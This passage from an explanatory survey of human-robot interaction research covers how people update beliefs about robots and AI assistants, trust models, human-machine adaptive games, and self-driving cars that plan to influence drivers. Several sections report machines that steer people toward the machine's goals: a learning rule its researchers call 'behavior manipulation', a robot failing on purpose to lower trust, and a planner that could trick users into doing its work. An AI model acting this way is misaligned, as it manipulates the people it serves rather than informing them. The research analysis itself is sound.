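Those who had insisted on their own plan when carrying the table switched sides 21 per cent of the time, compared with 48 per cent for the 65 people who had not met the robot before. If the first task had only sorted stubborn people from adaptable ones, the adaptable group should have switched more often than the newcomers, about 67 per cent of the time. They switched 50 per cent of the time, close to the newcomers' rate. The samples are small and the researchers recruited them separately, so this is only suggestive,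 but it fits the idea that carrying the table changed some people rather than just revealing what they were like.

Their comments support this. Everyone who had insisted on their own plan with the table had also seen the robot give in, and many expected it to do so again. One person wrote, "I knew that the robot would change if I stood my ground". Those who had adapted had never seen the robot give in, so they had no particular reason to expect it. Of those who adapted with the table but not in the hallway, 29 per cent gave a reason specific to the hallway, saying that they were already on the correct side because people should walk on the right.

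The speech experiment is further evidence that adaptability isn't a fixed trait, because the share of people who switched ranged from 60 to 100 per cent depending on what the robot could say. An estimate of adaptability is probably useful within a single job, where the robot can use it to decide when to stop pressing its plan. The robot should largely start the estimate again when the job or its way of asking changes. It should also take into account what the person has seen it do. Nikolaidis suggests that people become less adaptable as they come to believe that the robot will adapt to them, but he leaves this for future work. The bounded-memory model can't represent this effect, because the person in the model remembers only the last few steps and has no expectations about what the robot will do next.

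## People whose picture of the robot changes by degrees

Real people seem to become slightly more doubtful about a robot, and to revise their opinion of how it lifts bottles after seeing it drop a plate. Neither the best-response model nor the bounded-memory model can represent these changes, because in the first a person either learns a row or doesn't, and in the second she either switches plans or keeps her own.

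### Judging a robot by one task

Cha, Dragan and Srinivasa (2015), in *Perceived Robot Capability*, distinguish what a robot can do from what people think it can do. In their main study, 186 people each watched two of eight online videos in which a robot fetched a microwave meal while a man washed dishes nearby. The robot dropped the meal in four of the videos. In most of the eight, it chatted about basketball, warned the man that it was about to move backwards, or did both. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how capable each robot was of fourteen household jobs, including laundry, lawn work and child care.

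Robots that delivered the meal averaged 5.3 and robots that dropped it averaged 4.0. Few of the fourteen jobs involve carrying food, so people were probably drawing conclusions about jobs they had not seen the robot attempt. Robots that talked scored 0.4 points higher on these physical jobs than silent ones, although talking doesn't help a robot do them. *Effects of Speech On Perceived Capability*, by Cha, Dragan and colleagues, reports a difference of 0.6 in a smaller study of 48 people.

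Chatting also seemed to make failure more damaging. The chatty robots averaged 5.6 when they succeeded and 3.9 when they failed, while the robots that gave warnings averaged 5.2 and 4.1. Participants' comments suggest that small talk raised their expectations, but Cha and colleagues found no significant interaction, so the difference could be due to chance. In a separate study, the researchers doubled the robot's speed, and participants noticed the change but rated the robot about the same.

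These findings count against the assumption that seeing one action teaches a person nothing about the others. But they conflict with the table-clearing results less than they seem to. Someone who sees the blue bin fall may well think less of the robot in general without learning from it that she should empty the far bottle.

### Learning how people learn

Tian, Tomizuka and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Modeling and Influencing the Dynamics of Human Learning*, let a person's picture of the robot change by any amount, and they use data to find out how it changes. Their main example is someone steering a robot arm that doesn't respond as she expects. Her internal model, m, is a short list of numbers, such as how far the arm moves for a given command and how much it lags in one direction. She gives commands that would be close to the best ones if m were correct, with random errors that follow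 the Boltzmann formula. She then sees where the arm goes, and m changes:

next m = f(first m, everything she has done and seen so far)

In the all-or-nothing model, f either leaves her beliefs about a row unchanged or replaces them with the truth. Tian and colleagues don't assume f works this way. Because nobody can observe m, they have to infer both m and f from her commands.

As a simplified example, suppose a robot arm moves 0.4 cm for each unit of command, and its user wants to move it 2 cm. If she thinks it moves 0.5 cm per unit, she commands 4 units and the arm stops at 1.6 cm. On her next two attempts she commands 4.4 and then 4.7 units. Those would be the right commands for an arm that moved about 0.45 and 0.43 cm per unit, so the error in her estimate has roughly halved each time. A rule that closes half the gap between her estimate and the true value after every attempt would explain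 what she did.

Real commands are noisier than this, so the method looks for the f and the first m that make the recorded commands most probable. The best command depends on m, so an exact search would have to solve a new planning problem at each step of each recording. Tian and colleagues avoid this with a standard approximation from control engineering. They treat the arm's movement as proportional to the command, and the penalties as proportional to the squares of the effort and the distance from the target. A formula then gives the best command for any m. They represent f with a transformer, a type of neural network that can imitate many learning rules, though it is hard to tell afterwards which rule it has learned.

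The robot can use f to plan. Its Markov decision process includes m in the state, and at each step the arm carries out the average of her command and the robot's. When the robot's job is to teach, it loses points for the squared error in m and for the squared difference between her command and what the arm does. This rewards correcting her quickly and then no longer interfering. In other tasks, Tian and colleagues removed the reward for teaching, so the robot would change her mind only if that helped with the job, as in table clearing.

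### From simulated learners to a real arm

Tian and colleagues first tested the method on simulated people, whose learning rules they knew. They collected 50 demonstrations for each task. In one task, the simulated person had to keep a spacecraft upright as it landed, and in another, they had to steer an arm with a defective motor. Some simulated people adjusted a little after every observation, and others ignored small surprises. A robot that planned with the learned f corrected their internal models about as fast as a robot that knew the true rule, and much faster than the simulated people improved without help.

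The robot usually stopped intervening once the person understood. The exception was the arm task with the learner who ignored small surprises. Her remaining error was too small for her to notice, so the robot kept correcting her commands.

In two further tasks, the person understood the arm but had a poor plan. For instance, she wanted to put an object in one of three trays but hadn't noticed that only one had room. The robot that modelled her learning pushed hard toward the right tray early and needed to help less later. A robot that modelled her as never changing her mind pushed too weakly to change her plan, and eventually let her steer.

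In the study with real people, Tian and colleagues recorded 12 participants learning to steer an arm and fitted f to the recordings. They then tested the teaching robot on 10 others. Participants guided the arm around four targets by pointing a finger at a webcam, while software made the arm drift in one direction. Each person steered two arms with different drifts, one that taught and one that did not, for three runs of about a minute each. The teaching robot began by exaggerating the drift.

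People gave commands closer to the best possible ones when the robot taught them (F(1,19) = 12.943, p = 0.001), but they did not rate their own performance or their understanding of the arm any higher (p = 0.689 and p = 0.299).

The result is promising, but the study was very small and all the participants had technical backgrounds. The robot's commands made up half of what the arm did throughout, so we don't know how well people would have steered alone afterwards. The study also didn't test a robot that simply exaggerated the drift for the first few seconds, which might have taught people just as well without a model of learning.

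### A belief that shifts with each failure

A robot can also assume a learning rule instead of fitting one. The usual choice is Bayes' rule. For each possibility, a person multiplies the probability she gave it before by the probability of what she has just seen if it were true, then rescales the results to add up to 1. Dragan uses the rule for a robot that infers what a person wants, but a person can infer a robot's goal in the same way. Suppose she thinks the robot is equally likely to be reaching for the left or the right bottle. If the arm's path is four times as likely when the robot is reaching for the right bottle, she should be 80 per cent sure that it is going right.

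For a belief about ability, she needs to estimate how often the robot succeeds. The rule that Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, use as a benchmark treats her starting belief p as if it came from w earlier attempts. After she has seen c successes and f failures, her new belief is

(w × p + c) / (w + c + f)

A large w means that she holds her starting belief firmly.

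In the case of the far bottle, suppose the person has already moved the bin and counts the effort of emptying the bottle as a loss of 1 point. If she leaves it full, the team gets 4 points if the robot lifts it and nothing if the robot stalls. If she empties it, the team gets 4 points for certain, which is worth 3 to her after subtracting the effort. She will therefore leave it full as long as she thinks the robot has more than a 75 per cent chance of lifting it.

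Suppose she starts at 85 per cent, with w = 10. The first failure lowers her belief to 8.5/11, or 77 per cent, and she still leaves the bottle full. The second failure lowers her belief to 71 per cent, and she empties the bottle. The best-response person would have had a 90 per cent chance of emptying it after the first failure.

The next table shows how the result depends on w. The last column gives the number of rounds that must remain for the robot to do better by failing than by staying idle for 2 points a round. (She does not count its success with an emptied bottle as evidence about full ones.)

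| w | Belief after one failure | After two | After three | Failures before she empties the bottle | Rounds needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 71% | 61% | 53% | 1 | 3 |
| 10 | 77% | 71% | 65% | 2 | 5 |
| 20 | 81% | 77% | 74% | 3 | 7 |

With three rounds left, the robot following the all-or-nothing rule goes for both bottles, for an expected 7.6 points. If she is a Bayesian with w = 10, the robot will fail in the first two rounds and the team will get 4 points in total, while staying idle would have earned 6. With five or more rounds left, failing first is right for both kinds of person, but the robot has to persist after the first failure. If it asks her then what she would do next time, she will give the same answer as before, and it will conclude that she has learned nothing, even though she is most of the way to changing her mind.

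### Trust as a belief about ability

The robot that drops bottles to warn a person about a wine glass relies on the person gradually changing their estimate of its ability. Chen and colleagues call this estimate trust. They fitted their model to data from 222 people online, who rated their trust from 1 to 7 after each object.

The model has three steps. First, each outcome raises or lowers the person's trust by an amount that depends on how much she already trusts the robot. In the data, a success raised trust most when trust was low, and a failure lowered it most when trust was high. Second, the model converts trust into a belief that the robot will succeed with a given object, using a separate curve for each object. Third, the person compares the expected payoff of letting the robot continue with the payoff of zero for stepping in, and chooses with some randomness.

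The third step explains why the robot should take the bottles first. By the formula and payoffs that Chen and colleagues use, a person who gives the robot a 60 per cent chance with every object lets it take a bottle 65 per cent of the time, the can 40 per cent and the glass only 14 per cent. If her belief rises to 90 per cent, the figures become 71, 80 and 86 per cent. More trust therefore makes little difference to the bottles and a great deal to the glass. (The formula has an odd consequence: someone certain that the robot can lift a bottle still stops it 27 per cent of the time, because a bottle is worth only 1 point.)

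The evidence that trust improves the predictions is weak. Chen and colleagues compared their trust model with one in which beliefs about each object never change. The trust model had the higher log-likelihood, −153.4 versus −156.4, but it has three more parameters for predicting choices. By a rough likelihood-ratio test, a gain at least this large would occur about one time in nine even if trust made no difference.

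The experiments were more convincing. Chen and colleagues compared a robot that planned using the trust model with one that ignored trust and began with the glass, the most valuable object. Both robots always succeeded. Teams with the trust-planning robot scored more, both online (p = 0.006) and with a real robot (p = 0.004). People also stepped in less often with the trust-planning robot. Online, they did so 31 per cent less often for the glass and 54 per cent less often for the can. In the real-robot experiment, they did so 71 per cent less often for the glass and never for the can.

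Average trust did not differ significantly between the groups. The trust-planning robot did better by reaching for the glass later, once trust had risen. A robot that always started with the safest object would probably have done about as well, but the experiments did not include one.

A model of trust is more useful when the robot has to find out how much the person trusts it. In one calculation, Chen and colleagues assume that the robot has a 90 per cent chance of dropping the glass, and lower the reward for a bottle to 0.3 points, so failing on purpose loses fewer points than under the original payoffs. The robot reaches for the can first. It drops the bottles on purpose only if the person lets it continue, from which it infers that she trusts it too much. Over 10,000 simulated runs, this plan averaged −1.36 points, compared with −1.65 for a robot that tried to maximise her trust.

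Later researchers have applied the same approach to other tasks. In *Trust-Aware Motion Planning for Human-Robot Collaboration under Distribution Temporal Logic Specifications* (2023), a person supervises a robot, and her trust in it depends on which incidents it encounters, how it handles them and whether she takes over.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a single trust number is too crude for a robot with many abilities. People can be more selective. In *How Users Understand Robot Foundation Model Performance through Task Success Rates* (2026), participants judged whether robots run by large general-purpose models would succeed at a task. One said that their use of real test results depended on how similar the tested task was to the new one. This strategy lies between partial adaptation, which carries nothing over from one task to another, and a single trust number, which applies everything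 learned on one task to all the others.

### How people update their beliefs about an AI

Biswas and colleagues measured how much of people's picture of an AI assistant carries over. They had 240 people do three tasks with a simulated assistant, which was right 30 per cent of the time at finding grammar errors, 60 per cent at planning a day's travel and 90 per cent at answering questions about pictures. Each task had ten trials. In each trial, participants chose whether to let the assistant answer, saw whether it was right, and then said how likely they thought it was to be right next time.

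Someone who finished one task with a belief 10 points higher began the next with a belief 3 to 4 points higher. Biswas and colleagues treat resetting the belief completely between tasks as the rational response. That seems too strict, because a system's skill at one task is some evidence of its skill at the next. If the same proportion held for table clearing, a person whose belief about the closest bottle, where failure matters less, fell by 8 points would lower her belief about the far one by only about 3.

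Within each task, people revised their beliefs in the right direction but only about half as far as the Bayesian benchmark. For most people, the researchers set w from participants' own answers about what they would believe after one success or one failure, so many participants revised their beliefs less than they had said they would.

*The Belief Update Gate* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) reanalysed the same data and found that people's answers stayed exactly the same from one trial to the next 67.3 per cent of the time, a different pattern from the slow, steady learning that the average suggests. Among the answers that did change, the average revision was 95 per cent of the Bayesian step. People were more likely to change their answer when the outcome was further from what they had expected. When they did, they moved it about a fifth of the way towards the outcome.

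This makes the all-or-nothing model look better than it did at the start, since most observations changed nothing and a minority changed a good deal. If a person at 85 per cent moved a fifth of the way towards zero after a failure, she would drop to about 68 per cent and empty the bottle. To a robot, she would look like someone who learns all at once, though her probability of learning would be closer to one in three than to nine in ten, or somewhat above one in three because the failure surprised her. Unlike someone in the all-or-nothing model, however, a person who changes her answer has still moved only part of the way to the truth.

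We should be careful with this comparison. People may change their minds slightly without changing their answers, because they round or don't bother to move a slider by two points. Selecting only the answers that changed also makes learning look faster. And a stalled arm, with an experimenter explaining torque, probably impresses people more than a wrong answer in an online quiz.

### How much data the richer models need

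The best-response model needs one learning probability and a guess about what the person will do first. Chen and colleagues needed 222 people to rate their trust repeatedly for a task with three kinds of object. Tian and colleagues used recordings of only 12 people, but their work covered only one kind of error about one robot arm, and they would have to learn f again for another task.

Their network also represents an average learner, so it may fail with someone unlike the people in the recordings. Tian and colleagues warn that if people have a bias that the model leaves out, such as short-sightedness, the network will compensate by changing how it models their learning, and the robot may then influence them in unintended ways.

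The extra detail helps most when people are learning something that varies by degree. No row of a payoff matrix corresponds to "the arm lags slightly to the left", so the all-or-nothing model can't naturally describe what Tian's participants were learning. For the far bottle, the robot only has to predict how many failures it will take before the person acts differently.

Learning a separate rule for each person would be harder still. Biswas and colleagues compared 18 possible rules on sequences of ten answers, and a rule under which the person never changes her answer fitted best in 36 per cent of the sequences. When they tested the method on simulated sequences whose rule they knew, they correctly identified that rule 60 per cent of the time, but most of the other rules they tested less than 20 per cent of the time. A household robot would therefore still not know how its owner learns after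 watching her react to ten failures, which is more than most owners would tolerate.

Robots may also need to keep track of what people believe about things other than the robot. *Inferring World Belief States in Dynamic Real-World Environments* (Kolb, Garg and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that infers what a teammate knows about the state of a house as the two move around it. The paper reports tests in simulation and on a real robot. A person who doesn't know that the far bottle is full may need to be told about it before she needs to learn about the motors.

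For table clearing, the robot could manage with much less. It could treat the number of failures the person needs as a hidden state, as the earlier planner treated adaptability. If one, two and three failures seemed equally likely, the robot should start teaching only if at least five rounds remained. It could then revise those odds each time she left the bottle full.

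## When person and machine both keep adjusting

In the models so far, the person learns about the robot, and the robot follows a plan that accounts for her learning. Many machines also change their behaviour as they run. The person and the machine then adapt to each other, and it isn't obvious what behaviour they will settle into.

Two people who keep adjusting to each other usually reach a Nash equilibrium. Braun, Ortega and Wolpert (2009), in *Nash Equilibria in Multi-Agent Motor Interactions*, turned the prisoner's dilemma and a rope-pulling game into movement tasks in which players competed for control while trying to save effort. Pairs mostly reached the Nash solution, but a single person who played both roles, one with each hand, found the cooperative solution. Chasnov, Ratliff and Burden (2023), in *Human adaptation to adaptive machines converges to game-theoretic equilibria*, replaced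 one player with a program and varied how the program learned.

### A game with one number each

In their game, each player continually chooses a single number. The person sets h by moving a cursor between −1 at the left edge of the window and 1 at the right, and the machine sets m. Each has a cost to keep low:

her cost = ½h² + (7/30)m² − (1/3)hm + (2/15)h − (22/75)m + 12/125

machine's cost = ½m² + h² − hm

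Her cost is zero at h = 0.1 and m = 0.7, while the machine's is zero when h and m are both 0, so their interests partly conflict. Participants knew none of this and could not see m. They saw a bar whose height was the square root of their current cost, and were told to keep it as small as possible.

To find her best response, we hold m fixed and find the h that minimizes her cost. That gives h − m/3 + 2/15 = 0, or h = m/3 − 2/15. The same calculation for the machine gives m = h, so its best response is to copy her. The two lines cross where h = h/3 − 2/15, so the Nash equilibrium is h = m = −0.2.

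If she knows the machine will copy her, she can do better. Replacing m with h in her cost gives (2/5)h² − (4/25)h + 12/125, which is lowest at h = 0.2. This is the human-led Stackelberg equilibrium. If the machine were fixed at 0.2, her best response would be about −0.07. But because the machine copies her, staying at 0.2 keeps it closer to the 0.7 that suits her.

The next table gives the costs at these two points and at two others that come up in the later experiments.

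| Outcome | h | m | Her cost | Machine's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | −0.2 | −0.2 | 0.144 | 0.020 |
| Human-led Stackelberg | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.080 | 0.020 |
| Consistent conjectural variations | 0.276 | 0.373 | 0.060 | 0.043 |
| Machine-led reverse Stackelberg | 0 | 0 | 0.096 | 0 |

In his doctoral thesis, *Dynamics of Multi-Agent Learning Under Bounded Rationality*, Chasnov (2024) explains that he and his colleagues chose the costs so that these points would be far enough apart to tell which one people had reached, and each way of learning would lead to only one of them. The game therefore avoids the difficulty in table clearing, where a team could settle at any of three equilibria.

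### Slow and fast machines

Chasnov and colleagues recruited 20 people for each of three experiments through Prolific, an online platform, and paid them $2 each regardless of performance. In the first experiment, the machine used gradient descent, taking small steps in whatever direction lowered the cost function. Here, that meant moving m a fixed fraction of the way towards h sixty times a second.

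The researchers tried seven fractions from 0 to 1. At 0.003 the machine takes almost four seconds to close half the gap, and at 0.1 it takes about a tenth of a second. At 1 it copies the person at once. At 0 it never moves, so they fixed it at its Nash action of −0.2. Each person played two 40-second trials at each fraction, in random order. The program sometimes mirrored the cursor's direction so that people could not rely on remembering where the bar had been smallest.

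The machine's speed affects what she learns when she moves the cursor. Suppose both players are at 0 and the machine is slow. She tries a few positions, finds that the bar is smallest at −0.13, and stays there. The machine slowly moves to her position, which shifts her best position to −0.18, then −0.19, and so on towards −0.2. If the machine is fast, m has already changed by the time she reads the bar. Her cost is 0.116 if she moves to −0.1 and 0.084 if she moves to 0.1, so she goes right and ends up at 0.2.

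As predicted, people's average action was close to the Nash value when the machine stood still (P = 0.20 for the difference) and close to the Stackelberg value when it copied them at once (P = 0.49). In both cases, their actions differed significantly from the other equilibrium.

The faster player therefore becomes the follower, which benefits the slower player. Here the person leads only because she adjusts more slowly than the machine, whereas the table-clearing robot leads by moving first.

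The result also rules out the idea that people, like the machine, adapt by gradient descent, taking small steps that lower their cost for the current m. If they did, both players would have settled only at the Nash equilibrium, whatever the machine's speed. In Chasnov and colleagues' simulation, which reproduces the shift, the person instead tries a slightly different action, lets the machine react, and then compares the costs.

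At the two extreme speeds, though, the machine follows a fixed rule, either never moving or always copying, so the person only has to find the lowest point on a curve. This isn't really mutual adaptation. The intermediate speeds, where both players are still moving, come closer to it, and there people's actions fell between the two equilibria.

### A machine that allows for her response

In the second experiment, the machine followed the rule m = L × h and updated the slope L after every two trials. L started at 1, so the machine at first copied her action. To measure how she responded, it played one trial with this rule and another with a constant added to m. If the constant is 0.1, for example, her best action falls from 0.200 to 0.183 and m rises from 0.200 to 0.283. The ratio of the two changes is −0.2, so she moves left by a fifth of the distance the machine moves right.

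The machine then switched to the best rule for someone who responds in this way. If her response has a slope of L_H, that rule is

new L = (1 − 2L_H)/(1 − L_H)

With L_H = −0.2, the new slope is 1.4/1.2, or about 1.17. But her best response to this new rule is different, so the machine measured her response again, ten times in all.

In theory, L approaches 1.35 and her slope approaches −0.54. At that point, each player's conjecture, or assumption about how the other will respond, is correct, and each player does the best it can given that conjecture. This is the consistent conjectural variations equilibrium, an idea that dates back to the economist Arthur Bowley in 1924.

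This extra modelling makes the machine worse off. After the first measurement, the machine calculates that raising L from 1 to 1.17 will lower its cost from 0.0200 to 0.0195. But the steeper rule lets her pull the machine further to the right with each movement of the cursor, so she moves to 0.24 and the machine's cost rises to 0.031. By the end, its cost has more than doubled. The method accounts for how she responds to a change in m, but not for how her response will change when the machine adopts a new rule.

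The 20 people in this experiment played 20 trials of 20 seconds each. By the last pair, neither player's slope differed significantly from the predicted value. Their actions had moved most of the way from the Stackelberg point to the predicted point, but still fell significantly short of it.

### A machine that reaches its own optimum

The third machine also followed a rule m = L × h, starting from L = 1, but it didn't estimate how she would respond. It played one trial with slope L and one with a slightly higher slope, compared its own cost in the two, and moved L in the direction that lowered the cost. In theory, the machine's cost in the first comparison is 0.020 at L = 1 and 0.026 at L = 1.1, so it reduces L to about 0.88 and starts the next comparison from there.

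This process should lead to L = 5/11, or about 0.45. If she moves right from 0 by a small distance x, the move itself raises her cost by (2/15)x. The machine follows by L × x, which lowers her cost by (22/75)L × x because she wants m to be higher. When L is 5/11, these two effects cancel, so the bar is smallest if she stays at 0. The machine then also stays at 0, and its cost is zero.

This kind of equilibrium is called a machine-led reverse Stackelberg equilibrium. The machine commits to a rule for reacting to the person's actions, instead of to a single action. If the person's best response to some rule produces the machine's best outcome, the machine can achieve that outcome by committing to the rule.

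By the last of the ten pairs of trials, the machine's average cost was not significantly different from zero. Chasnov and colleagues describe this as outsmarting people, and Chasnov's thesis calls it "behavior manipulation" in a section heading. People still did the best they could under the machine's rule. Their predicted cost was 0.096, higher than the 0.080 with the copying machine but lower than the 0.144 at the Nash equilibrium. So whether the machine harmed them depends on what it would have done otherwise.

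The machine was also given its target in advance. Its rule always passed through the point where its cost was lowest, so it had to find only the slope that would lead the person to stop there. Chasnov and colleagues repeated the experiment with the machine starting at L = 0 and again with nine different positions for its optimum, and people's actions moved to that optimum each time.

### How close people came

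The reported test statistics are detailed enough to work out people's average actions, which the next table compares with the predictions.

| Machine | Predicted h and m | Average h and m |
|---|---|---|
| Stays still | −0.20, −0.20 | −0.18, −0.20 |
| Copies her at once | 0.20, 0.20 | 0.19, 0.19 |
| Allows for her response, last trials | 0.28, 0.37 | 0.25, 0.33 |
| Adjusts its rule, last trials | 0, 0 | 0.04, 0.03 |

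These errors are small for people who could see only a bar. At the Stackelberg point, moving the cursor by 0.1, a twentieth of the window's width, makes the bar only about 2.5 per cent taller. Individual results in the first experiment typically varied by about that much around the average.

The match in the third experiment is weaker than the tests suggest. Chasnov and colleagues report tests on 20 people, but their numbers are consistent only if the tests used ten data points. With twenty data points and the same average and spread, the difference between people's actions and the machine's optimum would have been statistically significant. The machine's slope also stopped at about 0.53, significantly above the predicted 0.45. This explains most of the difference, because a person's best response to a slope of 0.53 is about 0.03. It seems that the machine, rather than the people, hadn't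 quite finished adapting.

### Other costs and other displays

Quadratic costs are unusually easy to search because the bar gets steadily taller on either side of a single best position and every best response is a straight line. Chasnov and colleagues therefore repeated all three experiments with 60 new people and a cost that multiplies powers of the two players' actions together. With this cost, the person should move left instead of right as the machine gets faster, from 0.59 at the Nash equilibrium to 0.43 at the Stackelberg equilibrium. In the second experiment, the person should continue to 0.39. The researchers report that people's actions shifted as predicted in each experiment, although their table of statistical tests covers only the quadratic versions. The reversed direction means that people weren't just drifting to the right.

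Isa, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Effect of Adaptation Rate and Cost Display in a Human-AI Interaction Game*, extended the first experiment to games in which one or both players choose two numbers at once. Thirty people played each version, trying to keep a circle small. The faster the machine adapted, the closer people came to the human-led Stackelberg equilibrium.

At an intermediate learning speed, the machine's cost fell almost to zero even though it had no model of the person. This is mainly because the researchers had placed the machine's optimum halfway between the two equilibria, so people passed close to it as they moved from one to the other. Still, the result shows that someone who can choose a machine's learning speed may already be able to steer its user.

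Another 30 people saw a heat map instead of a circle. It showed what their cost would be at 49 positions around the cursor if the machine stayed where it was. This extra information moved people back towards the Nash equilibrium and raised their costs at the middle speed. Isa and colleagues suggest that people followed the map towards lighter areas. With a fast machine, the costs there have changed by the time the person gets there. Someone who watched only the colour under the cursor would have done better.

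A difference in update rate may account for some of this effect. The program recorded data 60 times a second with the circle but only 24 with the heat map. If the machine also updated once per recording, as the published algorithm suggests, it adapted two and a half times more slowly with the heat map, which would itself push people towards the Nash equilibrium. A fair test would need to use the same update rate for both displays.

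### Whether this is best response

Chasnov and colleagues conclude that people's behaviour was optimal for the costs they were given and the constraints the machine imposed. The data support this, at least on average. The researchers also suggest that people formed accurate conjectures about the machine, but this doesn't follow. In the second experiment, the slope of a person's response comes from comparing where they settled in two trials. Someone who slid the cursor until the bar stopped shrinking would produce the same slope without knowing there was another player.

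Participants are also more likely to be using trial and error than working out the machine's rule. At 60 readings a second, a 40-second trial gives a participant 2,400 readings of her cost, and trying a bad position loses her almost nothing. In a survey afterwards, the typical participant rated the mental demand as fairly low, and one wrote that they "didn't understand the aim of the study".

The person in the table-clearing model has to rely on her beliefs about the payoffs, because she gets one score per round and can't try out twenty positions for a bin before the robot's arm arrives. A player in the bar game doesn't need such beliefs, because the bar shows the true cost of whatever she is doing. The bar-game experiments are therefore good evidence that people find the best response when they can search for it quickly and easily, but they don't test what people do when they have to rely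 on mistaken beliefs.

Evidence from other games suggests that this difference matters. *Capturing the complexity of human strategic decision making* (2025) finds that people's ability to respond optimally and to reason about other players depends heavily on how complicated the payoff matrix is. In *Belief over reward in human and AI competition*, participants who were better at forming beliefs about an opponent's beliefs performed better and stayed closer to the game-theoretic predictions. An average that matches an equilibrium can hide much of this variation among individuals.

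Outside the laboratory, a machine will rarely know a person's costs. Chasnov's machines don't need to, because they learn from the person's actions or from the machine's own costs. The controller in *Model predictive game control for personalized and targeted interactive assistance* instead estimates the person's costs while the two do a tracking task together. With ten participants, the estimates levelled off within about 15 seconds of a person starting to take an active part. The paper calls the resulting behaviour an "apparent" Nash equilibrium because it is an equilibrium for the costs that the controller has inferred. This is weaker evidence for game theory than the bar experiments provide, because costs estimated from someone's behaviour will tend to make that behaviour look optimal. In the bar game, the researchers set the costs and calculated the equilibria independently of what people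 did.

The other important limit is that these results depend on the person and the machine having different interests. If both had the person's cost function, the Nash, Stackelberg and reverse Stackelberg outcomes would all coincide at h = 0.1 and m = 0.7, and the machine's speed would no longer affect where they settled. Much of this section therefore matters less for a robot that fully shares its user's goals than for one whose designers gave it a goal that only roughly matches what its user wants. For instance, an exoskeleton that minimises its wearer's energy use might conflict with a wearer who cares more about comfort.

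Chasnov and colleagues note that people could reduce the machine's advantage by reasoning about rules too, but saw no sign that anyone did. The experiment gave people little chance to do so. In the third experiment, participants could in principle have accepted a taller bar in one trial to influence the slope the machine used in the next. But they couldn't see the machine's action, nobody had told them it was learning from them, and they interacted with it for less than 15 minutes.

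## People who learn to exploit a robot that steers them

When a self-driving car tries to merge into a busy lane, the driver beside the gap would usually rather keep her place. A crash would be bad for both, so their interests only partly conflict. The next table gives invented payoffs for such a merge, with the self-driving car's payoff first in each cell.

| | Driver gives way | Driver keeps going |
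|---|---|---|
| Robot car merges | 2, 1 | −10, −10 |
| Robot car waits | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |

Here each player does better as the leader. If the robot car commits to merging, the driver's best response is to give way, and the robot gets 2. If the driver commits to continuing, the robot's best response is to wait, and she gets 2. In table clearing, the team would still have earned 4 whichever player led, once both knew the payoffs.

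### A car that plans for the driver's reply

Autonomous cars traditionally predicted where other cars would go and stayed out of their way, which made them defensive and hard to read. Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016), in *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions*, made the car the leader instead. On a poster about this work, Sadigh and colleagues set out the planner as two nested calculations:

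driver's reply to u_R = the u_H that maximises R_H(x, u_R, u_H)

robot's plan = the u_R that maximises R_R(x, u_R, driver's reply to u_R)

Here x is the current traffic situation, u_R and u_H are the two cars' steering and acceleration, and R_R and R_H are their rewards. The driver's reward is a weighted sum of features such as her distance from other cars and from the edge of the road. The researchers use inverse reinforcement learning to find weights that would explain how people drove in a simulator.

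The car's planner found signals that nobody had programmed. The car merged in front of a driver to slow her down, blocked two lanes to make her take a third, and backed up slightly at an intersection so that she would go first. The user study suggested that real drivers responded as intended.

A later version, *Planning for cars that coordinate with people* (Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues, 2018), also has the car take informative actions, such as inching forward at an intersection to find out how attentive a driver is. *Influencing Interactions Between Human Drivers and Autonomous Vehicles* (Sadigh, 2020) describes a car that gives up a merge if it senses that the other driver is distracted. *Hierarchical Game-Theoretic Planning for Autonomous Vehicles* (Fisac, Bronstein and colleagues, 2018) adds a strategic game that lets the car plan further ahead, and allows for drivers who are not perfectly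 rational.

The driver in the 2016 model doesn't learn from repeated merges, and she treats the robot's plan as fixed. But a car that will brake rather than hit someone can't commit to merging. If she keeps going, it will wait, and a driver who knows this becomes the leader. With the payoffs above, she should keep going if she is more than about 85 per cent sure that the robot will back off. A driver who always gives way may never discover that it will, so the robot could keep its advantage until she tests it, perhaps by accident.

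### How the effect wears off

*A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* (Sagheb, Parekh and colleagues, 2025) measured how long this kind of planner keeps working. In the first study, 45 people online chose from a menu whether to yield to a simulated car or try to pass it, and 10 others drove with a steering wheel and pedals. Everyone met the car 12 times on a highway, 12 times at an intersection and 12 times at a roundabout. The car was rewarded only for slowing the person down and penalized only for collisions, so its goal conflicted with the person's more sharply than in an ordinary merge, where the robot is also rewarded for its own progress.

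The following counts are the only ones that fit the test statistics for the online group. On the highway, 21 of the 45 people yielded at the first encounter and passed at the last, and nobody changed in the other direction. At the intersection, 20 changed to passing and 2 to yielding. At the roundabout, 8 changed to passing and 4 to yielding, which could easily be chance. People rarely yielded there to begin with, perhaps because they thought they had the right of way.

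In all three settings, the people with steering wheels got significantly further along the road in the last encounter than in the first. They had practised alone until they reached expert scores, so they probably weren't just learning to handle the car. But they hadn't practised near another vehicle, and no comparison group drove beside a car that didn't try to influence them. Some of the improvement may come from learning to drive near any other car.

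Online participants escaped the robot's influence by learning to ignore the robot, while those at the wheel learned to anticipate its moves and avoid them.

### A response and the rule behind it

Sagheb and colleagues call a robot's policy influential if it earns more expected reward for the robot than the robot's initial policy and the person behaves differently from her baseline when the robot uses it. The definition doesn't include the person's reward, so it covers both a robot that stalls over the far bottle to teach her about its motors and one that tricks her into doing its work.

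Their framework describes the person with two hidden states. The first, z, is her current strategy, such as driving defensively. The second, φ, is the rule by which she changes that strategy, such as "slow down if the robot merges, otherwise speed up". Both can change:

next z = g_s(situation, both players' actions, z, φ)

next φ = g_l(situation, both players' actions, φ)

A single merge may change z and make her drive more defensively, but a dozen may change φ, so that the next merge makes her accelerate. The robot observes the cars' positions but not z or φ, so this is a mixed-observability problem like the one in table carrying.

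Sagheb and colleagues obtain the 2016 driver by setting z equal to the robot's own planned actions and dropping φ. The robot knows its own plan, so nothing is hidden from it, and the problem reduces to the two nested calculations. Other methods infer a person's strategy from her actions and predict how it will change. These follow from holding φ constant and having the robot treat its best guess about her as correct, so it never acts just to learn more about her.

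The earlier models also fit. In the best-response model, z is the list of rows the person knows and φ is her learning probability, which never changes. In the bounded-memory model, z is the plan she is following and φ is her adaptability. When people refused to step aside in the hallway because the robot had given in to them in the table task, something like φ had changed.

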